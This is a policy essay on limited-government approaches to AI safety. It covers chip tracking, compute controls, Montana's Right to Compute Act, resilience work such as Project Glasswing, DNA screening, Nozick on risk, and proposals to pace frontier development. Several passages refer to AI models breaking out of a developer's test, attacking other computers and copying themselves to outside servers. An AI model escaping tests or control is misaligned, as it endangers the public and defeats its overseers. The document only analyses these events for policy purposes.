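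Supporters answer the privacy objection by saying that the signal reveals little. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that works on AI risk, says that chips already send their makers data about temperature and power use. It also argues that if officials could see where chips are, they could safely approve more exports instead of having to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. Free traders have reason to take this argument seriously. Tracking also has some support on the right, including from the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, which backs the bill.

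A usage check would go much further, since a chip could count its operations, report large training runs, or refuse to work without a renewed permit. The committee's text requires only a way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and it applies to chips abroad. But it would also have Commerce study further methods. Once chips contain a remote reporting system, a later government could more easily extend that system to Americans. Congress could reduce this risk by barring the mechanism, in the bill, from recording what a chip computes or operating inside the United States.

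### Can anyone see a training run?

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that any of these controls can restrain AI development worldwide. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb needs enrichment plants or reactors, and rare materials whose suppliers others can watch. Satellites, seismometers and air samples can detect signs of the work. Inspectors therefore have physical evidence to check, though Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded them for a time.

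Koonin places biological weapons in the middle of the range. They need no huge factory, but a company that synthesises DNA can flag a dangerous sequence, and a state preparing an attack might reveal its plans by vaccinating its own people. He puts AI at the far end because a data centre that trains a language model differs "only in degree" from one that serves advertisements, the methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He adds that open societies would visibly comply with an international agreement while closed ones could cheat, so it would restrain the wrong countries.

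His argument is right about small models and finished ones but weaker about the frontier. His example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented chips, but Meta's 2024 model of that size took less than a tenth of 10^26 operations to train. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of the best chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing their finest patterns. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need land, power lines and permits, and satellites can photograph them. One that TeraWulf plans to build for Anthropic in Kentucky would have 401 megawatts of power, about what 330,000 American homes use on average.

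Those facts show where the compute is but not how it is being used. Koonin's comparison holds on that point, because a giant data centre has many innocent uses and an enrichment plant has few. The few chokepoints also matter only while dangerous models need that much compute. At the rates in the cost table, chip controls might hold back a determined rival for some years, but not permanently.

The problem is smaller within one country. American officials do not need satellites to find the five to ten leading developers, who publish their models and already file documents with states. Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make those companies more transparent. His argument is therefore strongest against a permit system for chips or training runs that is justified as a way to stop dangerous AI everywhere.

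### The right to compute

Some states have tried to limit compute controls before anyone imposes them. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Any state or local restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a version for other states. Lawmakers have introduced a bill in Ohio and proposed a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire.

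The Montana law would make it very hard for a state agency to require a permit for training runs above a set size, or for a town to forbid residents from running AI models on their own machines. It still allows laws against fraud and harmful deepfakes, and action against data centres that create a nuisance. It also requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

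A disclosure law like California's would probably survive the Montana test, because publishing a safety framework does not stop a developer from using its computers. New York's requirement that large developers keep a current statement on file before operating in the state would be more vulnerable, and a compute cap would be the most vulnerable. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but a developer could argue that a cap is not narrowly tailored because it misses small, capable models and catches large, harmless ones.

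The principle behind Montana's law is sound for a person with a home computer, whose use of it is mostly nobody else's business, but less convincing for a company with 100,000 chips, whose mistakes could harm strangers. The law's test can account for that difference, but judges must do so case by case, which shifts discretion from officials to courts without removing it.

Montana's Act also protects less than its name suggests. It binds agencies and towns, but a later legislature could repeal or override it with an ordinary statute, which is why the New Hampshire proposal would amend the state constitution. Because federal law prevails over state law, the Act has no effect on chip export rules and could not stop Congress from requiring a permit for a training run in Montana.

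## What can government do for AI safety without regulating developers?

Montana's Act restricts what officials may forbid, but it leaves them free to repair software, watch for epidemics, pay for research and prosecute criminals. These activities, like CAISI's testing by agreement, don't require AI developers to do anything. Koonin, who doubts that any control can stop dangerous AI from spreading, would shift effort to this kind of work. He argues that if capable AI will exist whatever one country does, governments should harden critical infrastructure, learn to detect AI-aided attacks, and protect model weights from theft. He compares this to civil defence and calls it "a lesser aspiration, more achievable in practice".

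The AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar view without Koonin's interest in national rivalry. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they treat alignment, making models pursue the aims people intend, as one defence among several. "Resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central," they write. They were launching a research group to study resilience, so they had a reason to call it neglected. But *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already argued in 2024 that limits on what developers build become less practical as more developers can build advanced AI, and falling training costs strengthen that argument.

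### Who pays for a defence that everyone shares?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily exclude people who don't pay. Repairs to free software are an example. Suppose 10,000 companies rely on the same free code, and fixing a flaw in it would cost $200,000 but save each company $100 in expected losses. The companies would save $1 million in total, but none will spend $200,000 to save $100, and each can hope that another will pay for the fix. Koonin makes the same argument about interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The findings would help every developer and regulator, but no single company gains enough to pay for as much research as the public needs.

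Limited-government thinkers have long accepted some version of this argument. Adam Smith thought the state should pay for public works that greatly benefit society but would never repay the person who built them. Libertarians reply that people often supply such goods privately. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1974 that private owners had built and run many British lighthouses, a textbook public good, and paid for them by charging ships at port. But those owners relied on the state for the right to collect the charges.

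Private groups and individuals also contribute to AI safety. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". People with far less money do much of the everyday work. In *Newsletter #017*, Gascón (2026) writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security patching for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The foundation that handles many of their reports stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October so that its people could rest.

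The public-goods argument covers only some of what people call resilience. A bank that repairs its own software keeps most of the benefit, so it needs no subsidy. If the argument is right, we should see companies fix their own code fairly quickly while shared code goes unrepaired for longer.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, though no law required it to. The project gave about 50 organisations early use of Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The Foundation for American Innovation lists JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft among them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. In June,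 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Repairs to open-source code, which anyone may use, have been much slower. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

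These figures make the project look worse than it is. Anthropic normally has people check findings before sending them to maintainers, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September that only about a tenth had reached maintainers, who had fixed roughly 8% of those. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly. But Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of data about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company withheld details and in effect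 asked the public to trust it.

One of Anthropic's comparisons supports the economic theory. The company also sells a tool that scans a customer's own code with a weaker, public model, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't report how serious the 2,100 flaws were, but the difference is large.

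So the shortage is of people to check and repair flaws. Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register, only partly addresses this. It told the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies and officials would coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to patch first. That could reduce wasted effort, since 1,654 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates. But for grants, the order said to look for money for AI tools that detect flaws, and Glasswing had already shown that detection was the easy part. Paying maintainers for their time would probably help more.

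### The October flaws in PHP

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team named Calif, with help from AI, turned two flaws into working attacks, known as PHP2Shell. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October.

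Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after the release. By the next day, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Later reports confirmed some successful attacks but no mass hacking. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, says the attack ravaged servers, which doesn't fit the other accounts.

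By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been "mass hysteria". Any defence that works raises this question, and here the answer is unclear. Whittaker credits both the quiet distribution of patches and luck, because the two flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers are still unpatched.

A libertarian can count PHP as a success for voluntary cooperation, because private researchers, a small foundation and the web hosts did nearly all the work. But the bugs had gone unfixed for two years because nobody had enough reason to fix them. The foundation's director told Reuters that it had one full-time staff member, and Whittaker notes that large technology companies don't pay their share for software they use. Government could offer a small grant to repair old bugs in such software without ordering anyone to do anything.

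Government can do less to help distribute repairs. Someone has to decide which hosts learn of a flaw first, and those hosts get an advantage over their rivals. If officials made that choice, they would have a new way to favour some hosts over others.

### How much would officials decide?

| Measure | Who must obey? | What do officials decide? | Who else might supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and warnings | Nobody outside government | Which flaws come first and who hears of them | Software companies, volunteers |
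| Disease monitoring | Nobody, if it tests sewage | Where to test and who sees the results | Universities, hospitals |
| Interpretability grants | Nobody | Who gets the money | Developers, charities |
| Security help for developers | Nobody | Which companies get it | The developers themselves |
| Purchasing terms | Companies that want the contract | What the terms require | Any large customer |
| Prosecution | Everyone, under existing criminal law | Whom to charge | Nobody |
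| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers | Which sequences and buyers need a check | DNA suppliers, voluntarily |

Disease monitoring has the strongest claim to public money, because nobody can sell an early warning of an epidemic to some citizens and keep it from the rest. It may also discourage attacks. The plan in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a country able to detect, trace and contain an outbreak is a less tempting target.

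The case for government help with developers' security is weaker, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for its own. The public still has an interest in preventing the theft of a dangerous model, which would hurt strangers as well as the company. Intelligence agencies can best help by telling developers which foreign hackers are targeting them and how those hackers work. Companies cannot buy that information elsewhere, and sharing it costs the government little.

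Mill would have objected least to prosecution. Trump's June order prioritized cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecution does little about attackers in countries that won't extradite them. The hacking law also leaves prosecutors discretion, though the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), after prosecutors had used it against a police officer who looked up a license plate for money.

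### When a purchase becomes a rule

A government that buys AI can make safety a condition of purchase, as any customer can, and developers can decline to sell. For example, the government could buy only from certified developers, an idea Ball discusses in Hyperdimensional.

Federal purchasing terms are hard to confine to government because developers tend to sell much the same model to everyone. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A company that retrained its model to suit an official's idea of neutrality could pass that idea on to all its customers. A law that imposed the idea directly would probably violate the First Amendment. Safety terms could spread in the same way, as the 2014 cybersecurity framework did through contracts.

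In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions on the programme a grant pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. Congress could apply the same limit to AI contracts. The limit would allow a term requiring that a model on a veterans' hospital's computers resist hijacking by hackers, but it would rule out the Pentagon's order that contractors drop Anthropic even for unrelated work.

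### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies by sending the sequence they want. Screening software compares each order with a database of dangerous pathogens, and if it finds a match, the company checks who the customer is before filling the order. Many suppliers already do this voluntarily. A law requiring it would regulate DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, so it is a borderline case for this section.

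A rule requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders is a good candidate for an exception to limited-government principles. The harm would fall on third parties, the rule touches only a small industry, and few honest customers need the genes of a deadly virus. Koonin, who opposes approval of AI models before release, treats screening as a template for narrow international agreements. Ball also expects the government to need a screening rule. Officials have also tried to get suppliers to screen through purchasing conditions. In 2024 the Biden administration told recipients of federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a revision of that policy.

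Koonin points out that AI is weakening this control because models can help design harmful sequences that no database contains. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that redesigned toxin genes often got past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned genes most likely to work. A customer can also split an order among several suppliers to avoid detection. Keeping up with such tactics requires frequent changes to the database, so somebody has to decide what goes in it.

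Public choice theory offers another reason for caution. Koonin notes that leading AI executives signed a letter asking for stricter regulation of DNA sequences, and that the letter did not address whether biosecurity rules should also apply to AI companies. The executives were asking for a law that would bind someone else, though they may be right about DNA.

### Spending and shared data

Programmes that regulate nobody still cost taxpayers money, and public choice theory predicts that they will grow. Companies that sell security tools will lobby for grants, and agencies will find new systems to protect. Congress could limit this growth by paying for results, with a set sum for each confirmed repair to widely used free software, and by ending each programme on a fixed date unless it votes to renew it. Interpretability research is harder to fund by results because nobody can list the discoveries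 in advance. A libertarian might also object that such research will give regulators better tools, but those tools could reduce official discretion, since a licensing agency relies on judgment mainly because its tests are poor.

Data sharing is the more serious worry. Singapore's government told citizens that it would use its Covid-19 contact-tracing data only to trace contacts, then admitted in January 2021 that police could use it in criminal investigations. One reason to prefer sewage samples to clinic records is that a sample from a whole town reveals much less about any one person.

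Lists of software flaws are also dangerous because the government may exploit the flaws itself or lose them to hackers. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so it could use it for spying, until hackers obtained and published its method of attack. In 2017, criminals and hostile states used that method in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, and in the NotPetya attack. Trump's June order has the Treasury consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, where companies would report unfixed flaws. Companies might reasonably withhold reports unless Congress barred the clearinghouse from sharing these flaws with anyone who wants to exploit them.

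### When the developer's own system is the danger

Defence works best against outside attackers who use AI and does much less when a developer loses control of its own system. Better security at Hugging Face might have kept OpenAI's models out in July, but it would not have stopped them from breaking out of OpenAI's test or made OpenAI notice sooner. Prosecution doesn't fit either, because the hacking law punishes intentional break-ins and nobody seems to have intended this one. Ball wants private audits of recursive self-improvement because a developer may use its most capable models internally for months, and outsiders cannot prepare for a model they don't know exists.

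Accidents in ordinary use are another gap. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks, so some of the danger will come from systems they installed themselves.

Defence also does little to slow a race. Glasswing gave defenders a head start because Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back. In June, the company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Besides supporting defence, Koonin would require developers to keep detailed internal records of tests and incidents for a designated government body. He also sees merit in letting examiners demand fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, a power that California's law doesn't give officials.

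## Can limited-government principles justify stopping a model before it does harm?

Software patches and criminal prosecution do little about a developer that loses control of its own system, and no developer could pay the damages for a catastrophe that kills millions. The remaining option is to stop the developer beforehand. Mill accepted in *On Liberty* that government may take precautions against crime, but he warned that this power is "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish. The best-known libertarian treatment of preventive restrictions is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

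### Nozick on risky acts

Nozick describes each person's rights as a boundary that nobody else may cross without consent. He asks why the law should forbid crossings when it could allow them and require compensation afterwards. One reason is that nobody can compensate a person they have killed. Another is that if people could break a stranger's arm as long as they paid for it, everybody would worry about it, including the many people who were never attacked and so never compensated. Compensation also only restores victims to where they started, whereas people asked in advance could bargain for a share of the benefit.

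Despite these reasons, Nozick does not rule out every crossing without consent, because people often cannot know whom they will affect and nearly every act carries some risk to someone. A society that banned all such acts would have little freedom. Reason's review of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* gives the example of standing on one foot on your own land, across from a neighbour's carefully tended rose bush.

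So he considers three ways to treat an act that might cross a boundary. The law could forbid it, allow it if the actor compensates whoever gets hurt, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone put at risk, hurt or not.

When the law forbids a risky act, the person it restrains may also be owed compensation. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy. Other people may stop this person from driving because a seizure could kill somebody, but the driver might never have hurt anyone. The people made safer therefore owe the driver compensation for the disadvantage, perhaps the cost of taxis. Nozick limits this principle to ordinary activities that matter in most people's lives. Someone who plays Russian roulette on strangers, or uses an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, is not owed compensation.

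Nozick needed the principle to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. In his story, most people in an area hire the same protection agency, which then stops the remaining independents from enforcing their own rights. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought this prohibition was morally necessary because private enforcement endangers others, but that it required compensation. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation cannot make up for infringing the independents' procedural rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. These criticisms weaken Nozick's defence of the state more than his view of Russian roulette, since even an anarchist can agree that a bystander may knock the gun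 away.

Nozick also held that nobody may forbid an act merely because it makes a later wrong more likely, if the act is harmless unless someone then decides to do wrong. Buying a kitchen knife is an example.

### What this implies for a frontier model

Suppose a model has a real chance of killing millions of people. The developer cannot ask them all for consent, cannot compensate the dead, and could not afford a fair price for exposing everyone to the danger. Of Nozick's three policies, that leaves prohibition. The developer would also have no claim to compensation for the ban, because training frontier models is not something most people do, which makes it closer to the dangerous manufacturing process than to driving.

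Nozick's rule about later decisions applies differently to misuse and loss of control, though. If a model is dangerous only because a customer may choose to commit a crime with it, the rule protects the developer, and the state should pursue the customer. A model that might break out of a test and attack other computers, as OpenAI's models did in July, can do harm without any further human decision. The model arguably makes a decision of its own, but Nozick's rule depends on the later wrongdoer being responsible, and no court can hold a model responsible. His argument therefore supports advance restraint more readily for loss of control than for misuse, while most current bills treat the two alike.

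It is less clear whether Nozick would *require* restraint. A minimal state exists to protect people's rights, so it would have a duty to act if exposing people to such a risk already violated their rights, a question he left open. He also declined to settle whether rights may be overridden to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", so nobody can say confidently whether he would support or oppose a ban.

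### When does a risk become a wrong?

Some libertarians would justify acting before harm occurs by holding that anyone who imposes a grave risk on people without their consent has already wronged them, even if nothing happens. A man who fires a revolver at a stranger and finds the chamber empty has surely done something the law may punish. The difficulty is deciding how likely harm must be before imposing the risk counts as a violation. Nozick suggested that this threshold might fall as the harm gets worse, but admitted that the natural-rights tradition offers no way to choose it.

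The cutoff need not be precise to separate the risk of AI catastrophe from the risks of ordinary life. About 240 million Americans drive, and road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year, so the chance that a given driver will kill a given American this year is about one in two trillion. A model with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would expose each person to a risk two billion times as large. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher gave another reason to treat such risks differently. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, and nearly all of them gain from being allowed to drive, but a few AI companies impose the risk of catastrophe on billions of people who impose no comparable risk on them.

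Murray Rothbard, the leading libertarian anarchist of his day, took a much stricter view in 1982. He would allow force only against an overt act that threatened someone directly and immediately, and only with proof beyond reasonable doubt. That standard would not let anyone stop a training run. It protects people from neighbours who act on a hunch, and it works for punches and burglaries, where the victim can still respond once the threat is clear. If a model has already copied itself to outside servers by that point, it may be too late to respond.

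### Why irreversible harm favours delay over a ban

Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model now would bring society $50 billion in benefits, waiting a year would cut this to $45 billion, and the model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster.

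| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | $40 billion |
| Wait a year, with tests that catch every dangerous model | $45 billion |
| Wait a year, with tests that catch half | $40 billion |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | $35 billion |
| Never release | $0 |

A delay is worthwhile here only if a year of testing would catch more than half of the dangerous models. An indefinite ban is the worst option, even though the disaster cannot be reversed. If the risk were 0.01%, releasing immediately would be worth $49 billion, more than any delay.

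Some scholars avoid this arithmetic by arguing that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite gain. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits might be infinite too, because a powerful AI system could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that holding back AI in democracies would lower the long-run danger if authoritarian states kept developing it.

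### Four objections to stopping developers early

The table depends entirely on the 0.1% figure, which nobody can measure. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 25 or more, and a group that dislikes some activity can always claim that it endangers everyone, as preachers did when they blamed earthquakes on their neighbours' sins. The sensible protection is to demand evidence of a mechanism that people who otherwise disagree can check. The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence of that kind. Amodei (2026) forecasts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but this is only one executive's view of what could happen, whereas the July attack did happen.

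Emergency powers also tend to outlast their emergencies. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows in each crisis and never shrinks all the way back. The national emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty years later. Commerce's restriction on Anthropic's Fable fits the pattern Higgs described. It lasted only nineteen days, but the company's promise to coordinate future launches remained after it ended.

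Stopping a model at home would leave foreign developers free to continue. Koonin's point that open societies would comply while closed ones cheated is a strong objection to restraint justified by its results, but a weaker one to restraint justified by rights, since "somebody else would have shot him" does not excuse a shooting. Yet the state may coerce a developer only to protect people, and coercion protects them very little if the same danger arrives from abroad a few months later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts this but draws a different lesson. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and wants an immediate pause in AI research and development followed by a serious attempt at an international deal.

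The last worry is who would control AI while everyone else has to stop. Thierer fears an enormous transfer of power to officials, and Ball expects interest groups to capture any central regulator. Even OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which supports limits, acknowledges that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A ban that exempted the military would be the worst case, because the military already has the weapons and would then also have the most capable AI systems.

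### Outlawing superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in Reason, argues that the precursor ban would cover models people already use.

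In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object to the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years, its pause with no end date and its new cabinet department to monitor and control AI. They also see a contradiction with Sanders's earlier plans for the government to take half of the leading AI companies and spend the returns, since a paused industry would earn much less. They suspect the real aim is control.

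The contradiction is real, but it has little bearing on whether superintelligence would be safe. Sanders could want the public to own half of whatever AI remains legal. Their objection to the open-ended pause is stronger. However good the safety evidence became, people who want to resume work would have to persuade Congress or the new department, and the calculation above does not support a delay that continues after the testing is done. The criminal penalties also make a clear definition of "precursor" essential, because no one should face prison over a disputed reading of the term. Nozick's roulette example could justify a narrow ban on running a system that its developer cannot control, but the bill covers far more than that. Casar seems to have recognized some of the difficulty, and in November called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

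### A wait before the next model

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much less restrictive, because a developer could still sell a stronger model while waiting to use it for research. The burden falls on the developer, not its customers.

Amodei would, however, let a qualified agency increase the wait "substantially". This power could turn a fixed delay into a pause of any length without a vote in Congress. A statute could still let the agency extend the wait but remove most of its discretion by setting a maximum that only Congress could raise.

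The larger doubt is whether the wait is long enough to matter. Amodei argued in his September essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's model predicts that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they are far short of a year. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would, if it lasted, delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

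Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that once self-improvement takes off, models would take six more generations to reach a dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. A believer in limited government might still prefer to start with a short wait, which is easy to check and repeal, and to lengthen it if the extra time proves useful.

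### A limit on how capable models may be

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

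It does suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicts the next fragment of text about as well as a guess among four equally likely options, and a lower score is better. Like the compute thresholds in state law, a perplexity limit would be a number that companies knew in advance. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than counting compute, since much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

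Anthropic's chief scientist has published the company's figures but doubts that they can support a limit. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He also thinks that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its model more dangerous without changing its score.

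### Could developers simply agree to slow down?

In September, Reason gave the executives the obvious libertarian reply that they could slow down on their own. No law prevents that, but it would cost them money. Suppose two developers would each lose $1 billion if both waited 60 days. If only one waited, it would lose $4 billion while its rival gained $2 billion. Each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both might prefer that both wait.

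A binding agreement would solve this, but section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. Good motives are a poor defence against such suits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that bidding on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

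On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google under the Sherman Act for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some talks would need an antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. Working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down, and companies may lawfully copy one another. But in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each accepted the same invitation, knowing that their rivals had received it. Public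 promises by AI companies to respect a common perplexity limit could look much like what the distributors did.

The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many preferred official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop a private lawsuit like the one in September.

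Libertarians should find an exemption more attractive than these experts do. Antitrust law is coercive, so lifting part of it orders nobody to do anything, and an agreement would bind only the companies that signed it. But an exemption for a few named companies would be a privilege, and officials could demand favours in return. Adam Smith thought that no law consistent with liberty could stop people in the same trade from meeting, but that the law should not encourage such meetings.

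A general statute could meet much of that concern. It could protect any agreement among developers that only delays training or internal use, as long as the agreement lasts no more than a year at a time, its terms are published, and any rival may join. Discussion of prices or customers would remain illegal. The statute would also have to make the agreement enforceable, because courts do not normally enforce contracts that restrain trade. In the example above, a developer gains $3 billion by breaking its promise while its rival keeps it, so the contract would need damages larger than that. Outside evaluators like METR's would have to check for cheating.

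An enforceable safety pact is the least coercive way to slow development considered here, because a judge would only hold companies to promises they had made. It is also the easiest to escape. Many libertarians say cartels do little lasting harm because members cheat and outsiders undercut them, and a safety pact would face the same pressures. A developer that thought the danger imaginary would have no reason to sign, and neither would a Chinese company. The signatories could then ask Congress to bind everyone else, which would again have the state deciding who may build what.
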